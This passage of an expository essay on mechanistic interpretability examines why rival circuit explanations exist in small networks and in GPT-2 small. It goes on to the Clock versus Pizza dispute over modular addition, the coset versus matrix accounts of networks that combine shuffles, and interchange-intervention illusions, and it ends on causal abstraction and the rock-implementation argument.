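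One likely reason is that the larger networks have far more neurons than they need for one gate. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks with three neurons per layer to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small Boolean networks, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. As the tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits.

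Changes to training did not solve the problem. Adding random noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. This made the location of the computation more definite but its interpretation less so. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate without training, so an explanation can evidently meet the criteria even if the network never learned the algorithm it describes.

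To see whether the problem was specific to logic gates, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They could not list all its circuits, so they separated the small final part and fed it the values it normally receives from the earlier layers. That part had 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of them to the complete earlier part gives a perfect circuit for the whole network, so the network has at least that many.

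### Language model circuits that barely overlap

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can deliberately search for different circuits that produce the same behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their main task uses sentences such as "After Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Ann". A circuit is correct if it gives "Ann" a higher probability than "Tom".

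Their search gives every connection in the model an adjustable switch and sets all the switches together. It penalises a circuit for wrong answers, for each connection it keeps, and if the connections it leaves out can still do the task. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing connections from circuits they had already found. They tested each circuit with all other connections set to zero.

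The search produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both answered every test sentence correctly. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appeared in either. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times on the name task. The 20 circuits were correct 99.6% of the time on average and used 7,382 different connections in total, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, similarly few connections appeared in every circuit, although those circuits were correct only about 80% of the time.

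On their own, the 11 shared connections still gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues searched them for a smaller set and found three connections that gave the right name 86.7% of the time. These three lead from the input to the first block of neurons, from there to an attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. Chen and colleagues then tested removing them from the otherwise intact model.

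| Connections removed | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can do without any one of the three connections, but it needs the other two. If two are removed, it usually prefers the wrong name, which is worse than the 50% it would get by guessing between the two names. A researcher who removed one connection at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

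With all three connections banned, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when Chen and colleagues split the task by which of the two names appears first, the search found accurate circuits for each half that used none of the three. Whether the three connections are essential therefore depends on whether the two sentence patterns count as one behaviour or two.

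Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting such rivals. It assumes that each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's scores for the possible answers, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. There are enormously many circuits with a given number of connections, but their sums all lie within a limited range. If every score is rounded to the nearest multiple of a small number δ, and there are more circuits than possible combinations of rounded scores, at least two circuits must share a combination. The scores of those two circuits differ by at most δ, and a small enough difference cannot change which name wins. If the circuits outnumber the combinations by a wide enough margin, some matching pair must also share few of their connections.

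The argument shows that two circuits agree with each other, but it assumes that they agree with the full model. It also weakens as the number of tests grows. The proof counts each attention head and each block of neurons as one connection, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 connections in GPT-2 small and fewer than 10⁴⁶ circuits of any given size. If each score were rounded to one of ten values, 46 scores would allow 10⁴⁶ combinations, which is more than the number of circuits, so the proof would no longer guarantee that any two agree. Rival circuits might still exist, but finding evidence for them would require experiments.

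### How much of the difference comes from the search

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task in a language model has many valid mechanisms and no privileged one. Low overlap between circuits is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The two circuits share roughly twice as many connections as expected by chance, since random selections of the same sizes (1,158 and 1,289 connections) would share about 46. Without the penalty for reuse, two runs on the name task overlapped by 18.5%. The two circuits that share 4.1% of their connections also share 64% of their components (the attention heads and blocks of neurons that the connections join), though much of that overlap would also occur by chance because each circuit uses about 70% of the model's components.

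Many of the connections may also contribute very little. If 11 connections can give the right answer more than 90% of the time, the hundreds of others in each circuit add less than ten percentage points of accuracy. Two circuits could share the connections that produce most of the accuracy and differ mainly in the rest.

How much circuits overlap also depends on what they are required to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required only that circuits choose the right name, and the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they required circuits to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. They attribute this apparent stability to the broader requirement, which preserves connections that the name task does not need. But the result also means that some of the rival circuits were equivalent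 only by the weaker test. For example, a circuit might pick "Ann" over "Tom", as the model does, but give "Ann" a very different probability.

Search methods can produce different circuits for the same task in the same model. ACDC, the method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for their copying circuits, checks connections one at a time and removes any whose loss barely changes the output. If either of two connections can do a job, ACDC may remove the one it checks first and then have to keep the other. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC checked the attention heads within each layer. Together, the resulting circuits used 608 different connections, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

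Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this instability by extracting three circuits for each frequency band, each from a fresh sample of words. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest of their five models, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits performed almost exactly as well on one another's test data as on their own. Word frequency made little difference. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the same band overlapped by 38.5% and circuits for different bands by 36.6%.

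They also tested whether connections that the search had kept for only one band helped that band in particular, by adding them to the core that all the circuits shared. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. By contrast, in their two-rule control networks, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search removed. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways ablation experiments vary and shows that the scores of three published circuits are highly sensitive to such details.

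The findings of the two language-model studies seem to conflict on whether circuits for one task have a common core, partly because the studies measured the core differently. Chen and colleagues counted only connections that appeared in all 20 circuits. If a search kept each of 1,000 useful connections in 80% of its runs, only about 12 would appear in all of 20 independent runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the core common to all five recovered just 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while the core common to most of them was nearly sufficient. That larger core includes the attention heads that earlier research had linked to copying, so the circuits they found probably capture parts of one mechanism.

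Instability cannot explain all of Chen and colleagues' results, because their search deliberately made the circuits differ and the circuits still worked. It is less clear that the intact model uses all of them. Chen and colleagues say that the rival circuits are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads in earlier studies, which take over only when the usual heads fail. But they tested each circuit with every other connection set to zero, which shows only that the circuit can do the task alone. The intact model could still rely mostly on something else.

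### Tests beyond the training inputs

One way to narrow down the rival circuits is to test them on more inputs. XOR has only four standard inputs, but a network will also accept others, such as (0.1, 0.9) or (0, 10). *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* is the fourth post in *Which Circuit is it?*, an online series that applies successively stricter tests to small networks of this kind. The series began with a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, in which several circuits computed XOR perfectly. It then compared those circuits with the whole network on slightly noisy inputs and on inputs far from any used in training.

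Neither test produced a clear winner. When the network had trained on noisy inputs, its two best circuits remained practically tied, even on inputs like (0, 10). When it had trained without noise, the circuits differed more, but one matched the network better on noisy inputs and another matched it better on inputs far from the training data. Training without noise determines the network's behaviour at only four points, and its behaviour elsewhere is largely accidental.

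Testing the network and circuits on more inputs can eliminate any circuit that agrees with the network on the four standard inputs but not on the wider range. It cannot distinguish between two circuits that behave alike throughout that range but work differently inside. It also cannot determine which range to use, because that depends on the researcher's aim. A researcher can reasonably ignore (0, 10) when explaining how the network computes XOR on zeros and ones, but not when predicting what it will do with unfamiliar inputs.

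The later posts therefore used interventions, and then counterfactual tests of what the network would have done on a particular input if some internal value had been different. According to *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, counterfactual tests distinguished the circuits better than observation or intervention alone. But the results still depended on the framework used to define causes, just as the intervention results had depended on where the researchers drew the boundary of a circuit.

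Interventions can also distinguish readings that no input can. Two of the 24 readings of Ana and Ben's circuit use the same cut-off for every neuron and differ only in a gate in the second layer. On one reading, this gate gives 1 whenever NAND is 0, and on the other, only when NAND and NOR are both 0. The results differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1. No input produces this combination, because NAND is 0 only for (1, 1) and NOR is 1 only for (0, 0). A researcher can create it by giving the left neuron its activation from (1, 1) and the middle neuron its activation from (0, 0). If the second-layer neuron then exceeds its cut-off, the first reading is right, and if not, the second is.

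The 24 readings use only six sets of cut-offs, with four readings for each set. Within a set, the readings disagree only about combinations that no input produces. Swaps like this one would therefore leave at most six readings, one per set. The swap that can decide between Ana and Ben would remove half of these. The remaining three put the second-layer cut-offs in different places, which further swaps could test.

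### Which rivals remain

Many of the explanations in these counts are rivals only because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. Examples include the unused gate combinations and circuits that choose the right name but assign it the wrong probability. The choice between such explanations is empirically indeterminate. A large count of them shows that the current test is weak, so we can't infer from it that the network has no definite mechanism.

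Redundant circuits are different. Suppose a network computes XOR separately in two groups of neurons and outputs 1 if either group does. Each group is a perfect circuit. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, "the first group computes XOR" and "the second group computes XOR" are incompatible explanations, because they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But both statements are true. A conflict arises only if someone claims that one group is the only circuit for XOR. More evidence would not help us choose between the two groups, and the correct explanation mentions both.

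To detect redundancy, researchers have to remove several circuits together. In the network with two groups, removing either group changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that their results do not establish this kind of redundancy, because they did not run that test. The circuits they found might instead be different selections from a single mechanism that has more components than it needs. If three components contribute equally to an answer and any two contributions are enough, there are three smallest circuits, one for each pair, but only one mechanism, in which all three components take part.

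The three connections in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern, since the model can lose any one of them but not two. Because they form a single path, removing one should already break it, so the large effect of removing a second suggests that some of these connections also serve other routes. It is unclear whether the model contains spare copies of one mechanism or a single mechanism that tolerates some damage. Researchers would have to remove combinations of whole routes to find out.

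Other rivals differ only by convention. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 changes the name of a gate, and Méloux and colleagues left such variants out of their circuit readings. The size of the units is a less obvious convention. Chen and colleagues' two circuits share 64% of their components but only 4.1% of their connections. Someone who identifies a circuit by its components could call them two versions of one circuit, while someone who identifies it by its connections would call them two circuits. Both can agree on every connection and the result of every ablation, so the number of circuits is conceptually indeterminate until they choose a unit.

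### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

Researchers often prefer the sparsest explanation, the one with the fewest parts. This rule excludes circuits with idle components. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge it as an option, but in their experiments sparsity could not single out one explanation. They also doubt that a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

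Ana and Ben cannot use sparsity to choose among the 24 readings, because all of them describe the same circuit with the same neurons and connections. Sparsity also cannot distinguish between two redundant groups of equal size. If one group were smaller, the sparsity rule would select it, but the larger group would still work. An explanation that left out the larger group would wrongly predict that removing the smaller one destroys the behaviour.

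In language models, sparsity also trades off against accuracy. Circuits with three connections give the right name 86.7% of the time, those with 11 give it more than 90% of the time, and those with about 930 reach 99.6%. Researchers therefore have to decide how much accuracy an extra connection must add to be included. Choosing ACDC's threshold involves a similar decision. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved it one step up or down, the circuits became two to three times smaller or larger.

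Training networks to be sparse has not removed the problem either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested methods such as a penalty on large weights and found that they were only weakly linked to having a unique circuit. A more promising approach is to repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Repeating the search helps exclude connections that were kept in one run by luck, but it can still miss a redundant route that the search rarely selects.

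## When further experiments choose between rival algorithms

The rival circuits in GPT-2 small differ mainly in which connections produce the behavior. Researchers studying the same trained network can also disagree about what computation it performs. Three such disputes concern networks that add numbers, networks that combine shuffles, and interventions that seem to show where a network stores a value. New measurements settled parts of each dispute, but other parts depended on what people meant by words such as "algorithm".

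### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition starts again after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers often train small networks on this task because they can list every input and understand the mathematics completely. The network turns each number into a list of learned values, called its embedding, and after training the embeddings often lie on several circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to do modular addition with 59 numbers instead of 12, and argued that different networks use these circles in different ways.

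The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds angles. Each hour on a clock face spans 30°, so 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so adding angles requires identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. These multiply a value from one input by a value from the other, which attention can do.

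The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and doubles the midpoint's angle. It never multiplies the inputs. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, though sometimes on opposite sides of the centre.

| Sum | Angle of the halfway point | Distance from the centre | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 30° |
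| 5 + 8 | 195° | 0.71 | 390°, the same as 30° |
| 10 + 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° |

The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, which give the method its name. Doubling an angle requires only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons that turn negative numbers into zero can easily produce absolute values. The method's weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer together on another.

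### Measurements that separated the Clock from the Pizza

Both algorithms give the right answers, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. But a network also gives each possible answer a score, and the two algorithms compute these scores differently. If a, b and c are the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer, the Clock's score on one circle is cos(a + b − c). The Pizza's score is the same number multiplied by |cos((a − b)/2)|, the distance from the centre to the point halfway between the inputs. For the correct answer, the Clock's score is 1 for every pair of inputs, while the Pizza's is 0.97 for 12 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3.

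Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called distance irrelevance, which compares how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs that are equally far apart with how much it varies among all pairs. A low value suggests the Pizza. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, is high when small changes to either embedding affect the scores in the same way. The Pizza should have this symmetry because it uses only the sum of the embeddings, whereas the Clock should not. The researchers compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with fixed attention, which always weights both inputs equally.

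| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

They also cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs at certain distances, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. When they mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions, the measures changed fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like values.

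Zhong and colleagues identified the Pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores, not by the steps that produce the pattern, although the evidence had appeared to settle which algorithm each network runs. They had checked the doubling step only by listing the neurons' output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later described how the neurons carry out this step as numerical integration, in which many neurons contribute to a sum that approximates an integral.

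### One template or two algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the two algorithms are versions of one method, which approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us break a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, to add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, we can keep only the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Dividing by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 after dividing by 4 again. The answer is 1 o'clock, the only hour that leaves a remainder of 1 both times.

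The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up like this. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar with their circles. A neuron becomes active when the answer lies within some stretch of a circle. That stretch contains many possible answers, but each circle arranges the numbers differently, so combining several circles leaves only one. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and they found the same growth in trained networks.

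Their main evidence is that first-layer neurons have nearly the same form in every design they tested. Each receives one wave that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. In most settings they tried, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. This does not by itself show that the networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because any neuron that receives such waves is active on stretches of a circle, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. Networks that add with 66 numbers provide more specific support, because they tended to learn circles that correspond to exact divisors of 66, which the theorem would use.

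Whether these findings make the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm depends on what we mean by "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues compare their method to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the waves very differently. By "algorithm" they mean the strategy of the whole network, whereas Zhong and colleagues meant what the network does with one circle, so both groups could be right.

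In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made a bolder, testable claim that networks labelled "Clock" do not run the Clock algorithm. If attention had added the angles, the values that reach the neurons would depend only on the sum, and all pairs of inputs with the same sum would share one point on a circle. If attention merely averages the embeddings, the pairs fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. They found a disc in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Its neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which researchers had taken to be the mark of the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

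The older measures were also unreliable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side. These networks score like Clocks on both measures, but they do not add the angles before the neurons either. Their neurons receive the cosine and sine of each number separately, so the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, and 1 + 7 remains distinct from 2 + 8.

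Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues overstate the similarity between fixed-attention and ordinary-attention transformers when they conclude that the two are very close under all metrics. They calculated a statistic that is zero when two groups of networks have the same distribution of results and increases as the distributions differ more.

| What they compared | Fixed and ordinary attention | Ordinary attention and side-by-side inputs |
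|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate each neuron most | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.24 |

The two kinds of transformer still have quite different gradient symmetricity. In the ordinary-attention networks, a few neurons also receive a wave that depends on the sum of the numbers, so attention does some of the multiplication that the Clock requires. These networks are probably best described as Pizzas with a small Clock component.

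### When two procedures are the same algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also suggest that all these networks approximate the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum. But this map is modular addition, so any network that puts numbers on circles and adds them correctly fits the description. McCracken and colleagues face a similar difficulty because they place the method they say networks share at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which specifies the problem a system solves. Marr treated the algorithm as a separate level, since two systems can solve the same problem by different steps. At the other extreme, if any difference in the weights made a different algorithm, almost no two trained networks would share one.

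A more useful standard specifies which intermediate values have to match. Suppose a network is adding 10 and 3 modulo 12, and we replace attention's output with its output for 12 + 1, which has the same answer, 1. In an ideal Clock, attention produces the same point on the circle for both sums, so the swap changes nothing. In an ideal Pizza, the halfway point moves from 0.26 to 0.97 of the way out from the centre, and the score for "1" rises. The swap therefore distinguishes the two algorithms if an algorithm is defined by how it arrives at its scores, but not if only the direction that encodes the answer has to match.

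We can choose between the standards based on our purpose, but not based on any result of the swap. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. The shared template is enough if we want to know how many circles a larger network will need. Researchers still use both descriptions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that one task has multiple algorithmic solutions, and credits later work with unifying all known addition algorithms.

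### Networks that combine shuffles

A second dispute began when two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached different conclusions. The network is given two shuffles of five cards and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, and so 14,400 pairs. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, as do the numbers used in modular addition.

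In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for both inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each possible answer's matrix and sums the diagonal. For the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, which makes the Clock a special case of this algorithm.

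Several observations supported this account. Two irreducible representations, meaning ones that cannot be broken into smaller representations, accounted for nearly all the variation in the embeddings and 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One assigns each shuffle either 1 or −1, and the other assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. Chughtai and colleagues also reported extracting the product matrices from the neurons' activations. When they removed the part of the activations that corresponds to the 4 × 4 products, the loss (the error that training minimises) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that correspond to the separate inputs did not change the loss.

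In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found another pattern. The input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, and it was the same for all the shuffles in certain sets, called cosets. For example, the shuffles that move the top card to the third place form a coset.

They explained how such a neuron could test where a card ends up. Suppose it tests whether two shuffles together move a card from the first place to the fifth. The first shuffle puts that card in some intermediate place, and the second moves the card in one particular place to the fifth. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the number of the place where the first shuffle puts the card and subtracts the number of the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to the fifth. If the result is zero, the places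 match and the card ends up fifth. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues then tested the explanation with interventions on 128 trained networks.

| Intervention | Average accuracy | What the coset account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | Failure, since they encode different cosets |
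| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | Failure, since matching numbers no longer cancel |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | No change, since zero stays zero |
| Replace the neurons' usual function with the absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | Improvement, since any total other than zero now registers |

The last result is striking because the loss fell to a tiny fraction of its original value even though the researchers were not repairing any known fault. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. For instance, scores that count how many cosets two shuffles share will correlate with the diagonal sums. They failed to find the matrices or their products, except for the representation that uses only 1 and −1. Failing to replicate a result is weaker than refuting it, but the matrix account also gave no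 reason to expect the neurons' inputs to be constant on cosets.

### Checking the explanations with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. The representation matrices permute a small set of points. For five cards and the 4 × 4 matrices, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron is associated with a pair of points, and the weighted sum over all pairs is largest for the correct answer. A neuron that follows this scheme uses a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets, as the two earlier teams had each observed.

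This account explains facts that the others left open. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The more common one needs only five points, and therefore 25 pairs, while the other needs ten points and 100 pairs. The coset account also did not explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, since a function can be constant on cosets and still mix several of them.

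Wu and colleagues then tested how much of a network's accuracy each explanation could guarantee. A program used the explanation to build an idealised network. It then calculated how far the correct answer's score exceeded the others in that network, and the most that the trained network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The trained network had to be right wherever the correct answer's lead was larger than that maximum difference. A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to run the trained network on all 14,400 pairs.

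The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for all 100 trained networks. The new explanation gave a minimum of at least 95% for 45 networks, but close to zero for roughly half. Computing its guarantee took about a third as long as testing every pair. Many of the networks with guarantees near zero visibly departed from the scheme. In some, certain pairs of points had no neuron, and in others, the neurons did not all measure the points along the same direction.

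A guarantee of 0% does not show that an explanation is false, because the program may have used the worst case for details that the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their coset test. They did more damage to the coset account by repeating its interventions on a network in which it could not be true and getting results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them was not strong evidence for it. McCracken and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2025 that Stander and colleagues had refuted the claim that networks generally use the matrix method.

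Representations remain central to the later research. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies them through the mathematics of training, for finite groups in general. The remaining dispute is partly about what "multiply" means. In the networks that fit the newer account, the scores depend only on the matrix that combines both inputs with the inverse of a possible answer, but the neurons compute those scores by adding values and setting negative totals to zero. Two people can accept everything that Wu and colleagues measured and still disagree about whether such a network multiplies matrices, because one counts any process with that result as matrix multiplication and the other requires the process to form the products of individual entries.

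### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

The third dispute is about interventions themselves. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that swapping activations along a direction can make a network behave as if a feature had changed, even though the network does not normally use that direction to represent the feature. The swap can work by activating a "dormant pathway", which could affect the output but ordinarily does not. They call the resulting impression of understanding an "interpretability illusion".

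A network with three neurons can show how this happens. Its task is to output the number it receives. Neurons A and C copy the input, neuron B is 0 for every input, and the output is 2B + C. In normal operation only C affects the output, because A is not in the formula and B adds nothing. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network stores the number in the direction A + B. To test this with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input, the researcher changes A + B from 1 to 5 and leaves A − B at 1.

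| State of the network | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, undisturbed | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with A + B from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, with A from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, with C from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Swapping A + B produces the right output for every base and source, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, the same as for C. A method such as distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that pass this test, would not favor C over A + B. But the swap works only because it turns a difference in A, which has no effect on the output, into a change in B, which is otherwise always 0.

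Further experiments can expose the mistake. If we set C to zero, the output is 0 for every ordinary input, although A + B still contains the number. This refutes the simple claim that the network gets its output from A + B. We can also record B on many inputs and see that it never changes. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence of this kind before concluding that a direction carries a feature, though they do not reject swaps along directions in general.

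In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several developers of distributed alignment search, replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The claim about training is empirical, since anyone can repeat the search with a different procedure and see whether the illusions remain, but the objection to the definition is harder to settle by experiment.

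The three-neuron network shows why. Defining an illusion as an intervention that puts the network into a state it never reaches on its own would exclude the swap of C as well as the swap of A + B, because A and C are always equal in normal operation and swapping C makes them differ. Requiring interventions to avoid dormant parts doesn't help either, because what counts as dormant depends on how we divide up the network. If P = A + B and Q = A − B, the output 2B + C is also P − Q + C. Nothing is dormant in this description, since P and Q both carry the number. Their effects on the output cancel out unless an intervention changes one without the other.

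Like the comparing and copying explanations of the four-input device, the two descriptions predict the same output for every setting. The choice between them therefore depends on which alignment maps are allowed and what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to control the output can use A + B, since it works every time, but one who wants to know which neuron must not fail needs to know about C.

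### What made the disputes decidable

Researchers made the most progress when two explanations predicted different results for a test they could run. The Clock predicts that the values reaching the neurons form a circle, and the Pizza predicts a disc, so inspecting those values in the downloaded network gave strong evidence against the Clock. The claim that the three-neuron network uses A + B predicts that removing C will leave the output intact, but removing C changes the output.

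Researchers need to work out what rival explanations predict, as well as what their preferred one does. Stander and colleagues correctly predicted the effects of reversing signs and replacing the neurons' function, but those results would have favoured cosets only if other explanations predicted something else. One way to check whether a result favours an explanation is to run the same intervention on a control network in which that explanation is known to be false, as Wu and colleagues did. Bayat Makou and colleagues used their two-rule networks for a similar purpose. If the control network gives the same result, researchers need a different test, or a reason to think that the remaining explanations differ in more than wording.

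## Mapping any algorithm onto any network

In the three-neuron network, a direction that the network does not use had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). With enough freedom in choosing the alignment map, researchers can get perfect IIA for almost any algorithm on almost any network. Philosophers found the same problem with ordinary physical objects decades before anyone proved that it exists for neural networks.

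### Can a rock run a program?

On the simple mapping account of implementation, which Curtis-Trudel (2024) sets out in *Computation in Context*, a system implements a computation if some translation makes the changes in the system's states mirror the steps of the computation. Suppose a rock warms up in the morning sun, from 10° at six o'clock to 12° at seven, 15° at eight and 19° at nine. Suppose also that a traffic light's program goes from green to amber, then to red and back to green. If we translate 10° and 19° as green, 12° as amber and 15° as red, the rock goes through exactly the steps of the program, so on this account it implements the program.

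Around 1990, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind against the idea that having a mind consists in running the right program. Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. If so, a rock runs whatever program a brain runs, and the program cannot explain what is special about the brain.

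Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. Our translation covers only the temperatures the rock had. A real traffic light would also have responded correctly if a pedestrian had pressed a button at seven o'clock, but the translation doesn't specify what the rock would have done. Chalmers also treated the state of a computation as having several components. He required the physical system to have a part for each component, and the parts to affect one another as the components do.

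In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) defended only a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton. A trace is the record of a single run. Even if Bishop is right, a trace is of little use for working out how a network would respond to another input or to an intervention.

### Causal abstraction as an equation

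Causal abstraction is a precise version of the requirement that a system share a computation's causal structure. Let L (for "low-level") be the network and H (for "high-level") the algorithm, and let "Run" stand for the values that all the variables take when either of them runs. Two translations connect them. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

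τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

We get the left side by intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. We get the right side by translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The equation holds when the two results are equal.

We can check one case on the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the four-input device, which outputs 1 if both pairs of inputs match or neither does. The network's first two neurons compute x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 and turn negative results into zero, so they are equal only when the first two inputs match. The translation τ therefore sets B1 to 1 if these neurons are equal and to 0 otherwise. With the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, only the first pair matches, so the output is 0. If we then set the two neurons to 1 and 0, the values they would have if x1 were 1 and x2 were 0, the network's output changes to 1. The corresponding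 intervention in the algorithm sets B1 to 0. B2 is also 0, so the algorithm outputs 1 too.

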